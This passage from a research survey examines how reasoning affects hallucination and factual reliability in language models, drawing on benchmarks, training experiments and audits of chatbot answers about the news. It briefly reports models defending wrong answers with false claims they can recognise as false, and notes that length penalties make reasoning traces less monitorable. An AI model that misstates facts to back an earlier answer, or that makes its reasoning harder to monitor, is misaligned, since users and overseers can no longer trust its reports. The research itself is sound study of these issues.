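Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers in the history were correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. With reasoning turned on, however, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the system deletes each reasoning trace before the next turn, and the new trace does not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also helped the non-reasoning models, while telling them to check their answers did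 not fully solve the problem.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one false claim. When tested on these claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models could detect most of the false claims but made them to support an answer they had already given.

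Reasoning may protect less against errors within a single trace, where earlier mistakes stay in the text. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed one of Apple's puzzles, it often settled on a wrong solution early in the trace and used up its remaining tokens without correcting it.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add no more than six, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, could add more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

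Adding numbers is much simpler than most real work. A model can add them in any order, so the steps do not form a strict chain. Real tasks also often have several good plans and let a model undo its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their test necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

How a model tracks its progress also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter the model wrote out stayed correct, whereas an implicit count went wrong in a related experiment with 196 dependent tool calls.

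Leading models still struggle with long sequences of steps in late 2026. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which each event has to set off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score for sequences of 13 steps was about a fifth of its score for short ones. The decline was similar for Claude Fable 5.1 working through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but much smaller for GPT-6 Astra working through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

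### Research physics in 2026

In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that models could not solve most of its research-level problems. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The two papers use different problems, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the improvement is too large to come only from the choice of problems.

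| Correct answers out of 50 | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, changing it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem changes a published calculation from five dimensions to four. An agent has to find the method, adapt the equations, write a program to solve them and avoid numerical errors near the end points. One of the original paper's authors took about a day to do this.

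At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. The researchers consulted the experts and found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in each case. This kind of review is less likely to catch a mistake that the model and the expert both made, because nobody has a reason to recheck matching answers. Such a shared mistake is unlikely when the answers are this hard to guess, though some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

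With web search, Astra missed only one problem, which none of the five agents solved. Without web search, it missed three more and wrongly rejected two of those as impossible, much as the 2025 models had rejected solvable graphs.

The weaker models made some mistakes that would have been obvious to an expert. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged to the four-dimensional problem. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, which carried through to the later ones. This error is largely why it scored lower with web search than without.

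Claude Opus 5.5's mistakes were harder to spot. With web search, it failed on four problems, including one that nobody solved and one where it ran out of space before giving an answer. On the third, it took the starting values from a related paper instead of the prompt, and on the fourth, it drew a wrong conclusion about how quickly an infinite series converges. A reader could easily miss either of the last two mistakes in an otherwise competent calculation, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

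Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, so its true failure rate on similar problems could be from about 0.1% to 11% (a 95% confidence interval). The grading covered only final answers. A correct number that is hard to guess is strong evidence that the calculation was sound, but it does not show that every sentence in the explanation was true.

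*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower scores in the same month. The five models tested got 49% to 68% of problems fully right when they had to derive published results. When the researchers changed the theoretical conditions and the models worked without outside material, scores ranged from 19% to 74%. Tools helped four of the five models with these modified problems, but the models still made conceptual errors and left out arguments.

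The choice of models and the stricter grading of intermediate questions may explain some of the difference from TheoPhysEval. Faulty grading may also contribute. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded answers found broken evaluations and concluded that models were close to the maximum score on the leading benchmarks.

### Famous theorems and unchecked work

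AI agents have solved famous open problems in mathematics, as Chandra and colleagues note. Two examples are the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture", about connected clusters in random networks. Computers have checked both proofs, so confirming that they are correct does not depend on a reader noticing every flaw.

Models that can produce such long chains of valid steps have clearly not become worse at reasoning in general. But these successes do not show how often a model is wrong when nobody checks its work, because a finished proof does not include the faulty arguments the agents discarded. If a system makes 1,000 attempts and a proof checker accepts one, the result is a correct proof, even though 99.9% of the attempts failed. Someone who asks once, without a checker, would probably get one of the failures.

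Companies also choose which successes to announce. TheoPhysEval avoids this bias because it has a fixed set of questions and reports the failures, but all its questions have definite answers. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding answers they can verify, so the models may be better at such questions than at, say, judging whether a historical argument is convincing.

### Complex requirements and fewer hallucinations

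Researchers have to read unchecked work closely to measure its errors. Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) did this for a common software design task, creating class diagrams, in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*. A class diagram shows the types of object a program will handle, such as customers and orders, and how they relate. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 written requirements for 20 exercises and ran each one at three levels of randomness, for 60 runs in total.

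They then compared the requirements, the trace and the finished diagram. In one exercise, the requirements described a movie shop that orders any movie that is not available. The trace added a supplier and a restocking order, neither of which was in the requirements. The researchers also counted omissions and faulty reasoning as hallucinations, so their definition covers more than false or unsupported content.

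More complex requirements were associated with fewer hallucinations (ρ = −0.325, p = 0.011). The rank correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no consistent upward or downward relationship. Trace length had almost no correlation with the number of hallucinations (ρ = −0.011), although traces ranged from about 500 to 9,600 tokens.

This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The 60 runs came from only 20 exercises, and three runs of the same exercise are likely to have similar results. The same correlation in 20 independent observations would have a p-value of about 0.16, which is compatible with chance. The study also used only one model for this analysis.

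"Complex" also has an unusual meaning here. Rahmanian and colleagues calculated complexity from the number of sentences, words and different words in the requirements, so it mostly measures how long and varied the text is. They suggest that a longer description may leave less for the model to invent, but they did not test this. The result is compatible with the puzzle studies because a longer task in those studies meant more steps to carry out rather than more information to work from.

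They also ran the same 20 exercises once each on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Readers can estimate the number of hallucinations per diagram from the published percentages and averages.

| Hallucinations per diagram | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Trace does not match the requirements | 2.17 | 2.95 |
| Diagram does not match the trace | 3.38 | 0.30 |
| Faulty reasoning within the trace | 1.47 | 1.95 |
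| Total | 7.02 | 5.20 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newer model, made about a quarter fewer errors in total than DeepSeek-R1. It almost always drew the diagram that its trace had planned, but it misread or added to the requirements somewhat more often. With only 20 runs of the newer model, the smaller differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, comparing the diagram with the trace would have caught nearly half of DeepSeek-R1's errors but only about 6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A reader would have to go back to the requirements to find most of the others.

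## Experiments that change how long a model reasons or how it is trained

OpenAI's o3 gave more false answers about people than o1, but released models differ in more than how they reason. A cleaner experiment changes only how long a single model reasons. In such tests, mostly on models from 2025, a short period of reasoning usually makes factual answers more accurate, while further reasoning mainly changes how often the model answers at all. Training experiments are harder to interpret because few researchers can afford to train a large model several times, changing only one thing between runs.

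### Short and long reasoning on factual questions

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without search or other tools. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions often require combining several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died). They lengthened the reasoning by raising the effort setting, allowing more tokens or, for some open models, adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

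The prompt told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Given this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped it for these two.

Six of the models can also answer with little or no reasoning. The table compares that setting with short reasoning, which averages about 190 to 620 tokens. The last column gives the selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, calculated from the published rates.

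| SimpleQA, no reasoning → short reasoning | Right | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 92% → 91% |

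Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5, which gave twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more right answers and more wrong ones, mainly because it attempted 70% of the questions instead of 42%, while its selective risk barely changed. The two Qwen models got almost no questions right with or without reasoning, but declined more often with it. On FRAMES, where the questions require reasoning, all six models became more accurate, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 15% to 65%.

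Most of the benefit came from this first step. When Zhao and colleagues raised the effort from low to high, GPT-5, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, and their wrong-answer rates on SimpleQA rose by 9, 12 and 25 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's rose by more than 15 points, which cancelled over a third of the improvement in the table. Accuracy hardly changed for most models. Wrong-answer rates fell for some models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

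To explain these changes, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong at one level of effort but not at the other. For Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA, 93.1% of the wrong answers that disappeared at high effort became abstentions, and only 6.9% became right answers. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were to questions it had declined at low effort. In both models, the extra reasoning affected whether the model answered much more than what it could recall.

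The traces of gpt-oss-20b suggest how this happens. On a question about when a scientist received an honor, the model declined to answer at low effort. At high effort it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing support for that answer, and gave the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort, and concluded that longer reasoning brings it up earlier. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so 17% of the way through one is later, counted in tokens, than 46% of the way through a low-effort one.

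Using the extra computation for separate attempts worked better. Five of the models answered each question 15 times, and a majority vote decided the result. Wrong-answer rates fell for all five, including by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of the avoided errors again became abstentions rather than correct answers, so voting mainly made these models more cautious.

### Facts a model lacks and facts it fails to recall

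Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what reasoning can do without outside information. If training left no trace of a fact in the model, thinking for longer cannot produce it. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers, and let *I* stand for the amount of information about the right one that the trained model contains. Then, counting abstentions as failures:

chance of failing to give the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

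If the model knows nothing about a person's birthday, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the chance of failure is at least 88%. The bound is loose, since a random guess fails 99.7% of the time, but it holds however long the model reasons. It does not predict whether the model will guess or abstain, which determines the number of hallucinations.

Longer reasoning improved factual accuracy when GPT-5 mini had a search tool. On 200 questions about hard-to-find facts, its share of correct answers rose from 41% to 53% as its reasoning effort increased, and its wrong-answer rate fell from 17% to 8%. Without search, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens for no gain in accuracy, and its wrong-answer rate rose by more than 10 points.

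Many facts fall between these cases because the model has stored them but doesn't reliably produce them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied such facts using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They asked each of 2,000 short questions 100 times in each mode and measured the chance that at least one of *k* answers was right. The advantage of reasoning often grew with *k*. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, the advantage would have shrunk, because the models would eventually have found the same answers without it. Reasoning therefore seems to help models recall facts that they would almost never produce otherwise.

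Reasoning helps partly because it gives the model extra computation, even though few of these questions have steps to work through. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 21% without reasoning, 26% when the researchers replaced its trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and about 28% with real traces. The benefit of this filler peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

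The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the answer. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also got the answer right with reasoning off when the researchers supplied the facts from its reasoning trace, leaving out the statement that revealed the answer. Filler text of the same length did not help in this case.

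### When the trace contains a false fact

The statements a model writes to help it recall an answer can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled judge model to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26% of traces containing a false fact. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, the figures were 71% and 32%.

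Hard questions could produce this gap even if the false facts did no harm, since a model that knows little about a subject tends to get both the intermediate facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question. They used questions with at least ten clean traces and ten containing a false fact, and left out those that the model always or never got right. They plotted each question as a point, with the success rate of its clean traces on one axis and that of its other traces on the other. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

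If the fitted line passes through zero, a question answered correctly in 70% of clean traces would be answered correctly in about 60% of traces with a false fact. That gap of about 10 points is much smaller than the overall gap on EntityQuestions, so question difficulty probably explains much of the overall gap. The slope may also exaggerate the remaining effect. Some success rates come from as few as ten traces, and random error in the clean rates flattens a fitted line even when both kinds of trace are equally likely to reach the right answer.

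Comparing traces for the same question controls for the question but not for everything that varies between attempts. Some runs may start with a poor guess at what the question is about, and that guess may produce both the false fact and the wrong answer. A longer trace also has more chances to include something false. To establish cause, researchers would have to insert a false fact into some traces and a true one into otherwise identical copies, then let the model finish. Until then, a false fact in a trace is a useful warning sign that the answer may be wrong, but not an established cause. Keeping only traces whose facts all passed the check would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, but it would have required a search for every fact.

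In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), Haolang Lu and colleagues corrected individual steps inside reasoning traces. The models could accept a valid correction and still give the same final answer. This may be because the rest of the trace contained other errors, or because the model had settled on its answer for reasons that the corrected step doesn't reflect. The results don't show how often an accepted correction leads to a correct answer, because the study calculated the acceptance rate and the rate of changed outcomes over different groups of cases, as Yu and colleagues point out.

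### Rules that the model's knowledge cannot satisfy

Reasoning also makes a model follow its instructions more closely, which can conflict with giving true answers. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Much of the best-known work on these topics appeared at conferences, so the request was hard to satisfy from memory. The models had no search tool, had to fill in every citation field, including volume and page numbers, and could not answer "I don't know". Twenty students looked up the citations in Google Scholar.

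The counts below come from the published percentages, and the last row is what remains after subtraction.

| References out of 250 | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Real paper with a false journal | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| Invented paper | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
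| None of these faults | 31 | 163 | 53 | 123 |

Without reasoning, the models broke the rule in 66–75% of references by listing real conference papers. With reasoning, they broke it in 13–26%, but they also attributed more real papers to journals that never published them. One model listed Autoformer, a forecasting paper from the NeurIPS conference, as an article in an IEEE journal, with a volume number and pages. Both models also invented more papers with reasoning, though the increase for GPT-5.2 is small enough to be chance.

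Niimi describes this as trading honest rule-breaking for distortions that are hard to detect, but the last row of the table is more favorable to reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced 132 more references without any of the three faults, while the number that were distorted or invented rose from 32 to 54. Most of the references that stopped breaking the rule seem to have become real journal articles, some perhaps with minor errors in the details. Someone who checks every reference would therefore prefer the reasoning version, but someone who copies the list into a paper unchecked would be better off with real conference papers than with the extra distorted or invented references.

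Reasoning also affected the two models' overall accuracy differently. It raised the number of fully correct references from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 and lowered it from 158 to 123 for Gemini 3 Flash. Allowing the models to return fewer than ten articles might have prevented much of the distortion. Niimi acknowledges this in recommending that real systems let a model indicate that it cannot meet a requirement.

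### Twelve pairs of models

The experiments above changed how an already trained model reasons. Training may matter more, because it determines what the model does by default. Developers mostly use two methods to produce a reasoning model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, often traces written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

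*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an older and easier set of questions.

| Training method | Pairs | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 points | +2.2 to +4.0 points |
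| Reinforcement only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 points | −29.9 to −5.6 points |
| Supervised only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 points | −16.0 to +1.7 points |

All four models trained with both methods improved on both tests, while the others mostly did worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both methods in sequence reduces hallucination and that using either alone tends to increase it.

The comparisons are too uneven to support that conclusion firmly. The researchers did not train any of the models, so the data, rewards and amount of training all differ along with the method. The models that did badly were compared with base models, but only one of the four successful models was. DeepSeek-R1 was compared with DeepSeek-V3, which had already been post-trained. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses a single model with its reasoning switched on and off, so it tests the use of reasoning rather than the training.

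The study also reports only accuracy, so a lower score could mean more false answers, more abstentions or more reasoning traces that never reached an answer. Some of the models got stuck. DeepMath-Zero, for example, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, repeated the same flawed idea in about 18% of its failures on SimpleQA. When asked for a line from *House of the Dragon*, it repeated one invented quotation until it reached its length limit without answering.

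Better evidence that these models became overconfident comes from asking each question ten times and comparing how often a model gives its most common answer with how often that answer is right. The average gap on TriviaQA grew from 0.11 to 0.16 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.11 to 0.18 for Qwen3-14B, which had only supervised training. It shrank from 0.15 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Another test, of whether the models' internal states still reflect uncertainty, is unusable as published because nine of the ten scores are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

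### Rewards that treat abstaining as failure

Right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing both on benchmarks and when developers use it as a training reward. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

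Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.125. The right answer is 0.875 above the average, and the wrong answers and abstentions are all 0.125 below it, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a false answer. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the average drops to −0.5. The abstentions are now 0.5 above the average, so training encourages them.

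Several studies from 2025 found what this arithmetic predicts. *AbstentionBench*, by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested models on questions that have no good answer, such as those that leave out necessary information, and found that reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average. Linxin Song and colleagues reported in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement training could cut refusals by more than 80%. Their main test used mathematics problems altered to have no solution. Making such problems 10% of the training data restored much of the models' tendency to refuse them, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

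Junyi Li and Hwee Tou Ng point out in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) that when right answers are rare, each update depends on a few lucky attempts. This makes training erratic and can leave the model settled on a wrong answer. To address this, they check each step of a reasoning trace against evidence and adjust the reward for that step. The models they trained this way improved in both mathematics and factual accuracy, so better reasoning does not have to reduce factual accuracy.

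### Learning false facts from successful attempts

A reward based only on the final answer also reinforces everything the model wrote before it. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) investigated what happens to false statements in traces that end correctly. In their example, a trace places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts this, and then correctly answers a question with "Mount Everest". Because the answer is right, training makes the whole trace more likely, including the false statement about Arizona.

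The researchers trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. QuALITY asks about articles and stories, which the models first studied in additional training. A judge model extracted false statements from the successful traces and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. The researchers then measured how much more often the model chose the false statement after the update than before.

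The increase averaged 5.7 percentage points on QuALITY and 4.0 on TriviaQA. It averaged 0.2 points for false statements the models made about questions outside the training set. Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to how strongly models learned it, with gaps of less than 0.2 points on TriviaQA. The habit of exploring a wrong path and backing out of it seems to teach models false facts when the question is about knowledge, although it is a sensible way to solve a mathematics problem.

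The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where successful attempts are rarest. Models also became 7.2 points less likely, on average, to abstain when asked about the falsehoods they had learned. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the training traces contained a false fact.

Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a false option in a multiple-choice test won't necessarily state it in an ordinary answer. They therefore also tracked the probability that each model assigned to the false statement itself, which rose sharply after the update and stayed higher. The models learned false facts even as their overall accuracy on new questions improved during training, by about 9 points on QuALITY and 3 on TriviaQA.

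### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can change the reward so that a model gains by being honest about its uncertainty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with each answer. The reward is:

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is highest when it reports *q* = *p*, and it then equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement training made stated confidence less reliable, and this reward made it more reliable without reducing accuracy.

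The reward doesn't directly teach the model to abstain, because even a very doubtful answer has an expected reward slightly above zero. But an operator can withhold answers whose stated confidence is below a chosen level. Other methods train a model to decide when to abstain. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), by Enes Altinisik and colleagues, describes one called VeriFY, which trains a model to check its own factual answers. They score it on how many of its answers are right and how many right answers it loses by abstaining unnecessarily. The second score has a weakness that Yu and colleagues identify: evaluators must decide what the model knew before they can call an abstention unnecessary.

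### The matched comparison

None of these experiments settles whether better reasoning makes a model less reliable about facts. Yu and colleagues set out what would. Researchers would make one specified change and measure its effect on both reasoning ability (*R*) and factual reliability (*F*). A trade-off exists if

change in *R* > δ_R and change in *F* < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and loss that matter, chosen in advance. Suppose both are 1 point. A change that raises mathematics scores by 5 points and lowers factual accuracy by 3 would qualify if the uncertainty around each figure were less than 2 points. If the loss could plausibly be only half a point, it would not. Everything else has to stay the same, including the questions and the grading. A training experiment has to start from one base model, and an experiment on reasoning length has to use one finished model.

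Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources, 34 from their survey's collection and 24 from further searches. None passed the test, even when they dropped the requirements for thresholds and statistical certainty. The table gives their reasons for rejecting five of the leading candidates.

| Study | What it compared | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 12 pairs of released models | Data, rewards and training method all vary together |
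| Zhao and colleagues | One model at several levels of effort | It counts reasoning tokens without separately measuring reasoning ability, and willingness to answer affects the results |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Traces with and without false facts | Nobody inserted the false facts |
| Li and Ng | Different training procedures | Reasoning and factuality training change together |
| Lu and colleagues | Traces before and after a correction | It has no measure of reasoning ability |

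Three other studies also fail to isolate the effect of reasoning on factual accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reported more hallucinations in long answers from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than from the models it compared them with, but the models and the amount of detail in their answers both differed. A 2026 study by Kaishen Wang and colleagues switched Qwen3's reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the model got some questions wrong that it had otherwise answered correctly, but it gave more correct answers overall. However, the prompts and sampling settings also changed. *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (2026) found that training a model to produce shorter reasoning traces makes the traces less useful for monitoring it, which is a separate issue from whether its answers are accurate.

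The paper by Atmakuru and Goyal appeared after the audit's cutoff of August 30, 2026. It wouldn't pass the audit either, because it measured recall of particular false statements and did not test reasoning separately.

The trade-off therefore remains unresolved. Yu and colleagues stress that the lack of qualifying studies is not evidence that reasoning training is harmless, and a well-designed experiment could still find a loss. The answer may also depend on how researchers measure reliability. When GPT-5 went from minimal to low effort on FRAMES, it attempted 80% of the questions instead of 25%. Its wrong answers rose from 10% to 15% of all questions but fell from 42% to 19% of the questions it attempted.

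The missing experiment on reasoning length would need fairly little computing. Researchers could run gpt-oss-20b at low and high effort on a mathematics test and on SimpleQA, with fixed prompts and thresholds chosen beforehand, and report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for both tests. An experiment on training would need far more computing. Yu and colleagues propose training copies of one base model with the same data and computing budget but different rewards, and repeating each run several times to separate the effect of the reward from chance.

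## Records of errors in everyday and professional use

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how many false answers people receive in ordinary use. Better evidence comes from AI companies' tests on users' conversations, audits by journalists and fact checkers, and lists of errors that courts have found. Nobody designed these records to compare simple requests with complex ones, and each covers a narrow or unusual sample.

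### ChatGPT conversations

In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". The card for GPT-5.2 compared three versions of the reasoning model, according to the website Aigazine. OpenAI gave each version thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, and a judge model with web access graded the answers.

| Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
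|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 did better than either. All the rates are far below those on hard benchmarks such as HalluHard, where GPT-5.2-thinking averaged 38% even with web search. The two columns also show how a small error rate per claim adds up over a whole answer. If errors were independent and all major, a rate of 0.8% per claim would put at least one error in 5.8% of responses with about seven claims each. Since some errors are minor, the real responses probably contain more claims than that.

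For its 2026 models, OpenAI has reported results on harder prompts, taken from conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors. The new model answers the same prompts, and OpenAI measures how often its response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged error.

According to OpenAI figures in Claimer's *Public evidence library*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, though it repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors for GPT-6 Astra than for Sol, with especially large reductions at the lowest reasoning settings, which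 OpenAI says account for the vast majority of usage.

OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in normal use. A test built from these conversations may also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but mostly different questions. On a test built from the first model's errors, the first model will fail often and the second only about 10% of the time, although they are equally reliable. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so a conversation with a subtle mistake in the middle of a long answer is less likely to enter the test.

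### The 16.7% figure for GPT-6.1 Terra

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine work, in October 2026. Blake (2026) reported in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* that the model cut factual error rates from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort, and concluded that it "still fails roughly one in six responses".

That conclusion would follow only if OpenAI had tested a representative sample of responses, which is unlikely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality". The accompanying safety document, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), lists one test under hallucinations, which used cases flagged by users. The 16.7% is therefore probably the share of flagged conversations in which GPT-6.1 Terra made an error, and the 53.6% the share for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra.

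Another possible origin is an internal test that Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, describes as built from prompts designed to trick models. Either way, OpenAI picked the prompts because models tend to fail on them. A fall of about two-thirds on such prompts is a large improvement, but Blake is wrong to call 16.7% the "floor" for what companies will see in practice, because the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

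### Answers about the news

Journalists have audited chatbots' answers about current affairs, a subject they are well qualified to check. In a BBC study from early 2025, more than half of the answers from leading chatbots had significant errors. About a fifth contained factual mistakes, such as wrong dates or numbers, according to Stokel-Walker's *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (2026). The chatbots also altered or invented about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

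The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, followed this up with the BBC on a much larger scale. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

- 45% of answers had at least one significant issue
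- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions
- 20% had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information

The 45% covers answers with any significant issue, not just false ones. At least 25 of every 100 answers had a significant issue but no major inaccuracy, most often a problem with sources. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

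The EBU found some improvement since the first BBC study but cautioned that the two studies' results are not directly comparable. Both audits tested assistants several generations older than those of late 2026.

In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake images, wars and a royal dispute (Full Fact, 2026). Some of these errors came after Full Fact had published articles on the same false claims, so an online correction did not guarantee a correct answer.

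Full Fact's benchmark gave more favorable results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then graded repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference from August, when Full Fact asked specifically about falsehoods circulating online.

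The most common weaknesses in the benchmark were omissions and outdated facts. Some chatbots presented an old policy or figure as current. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A reader in Scotland could get a fluent answer that is correct for England and have no reason to doubt it.

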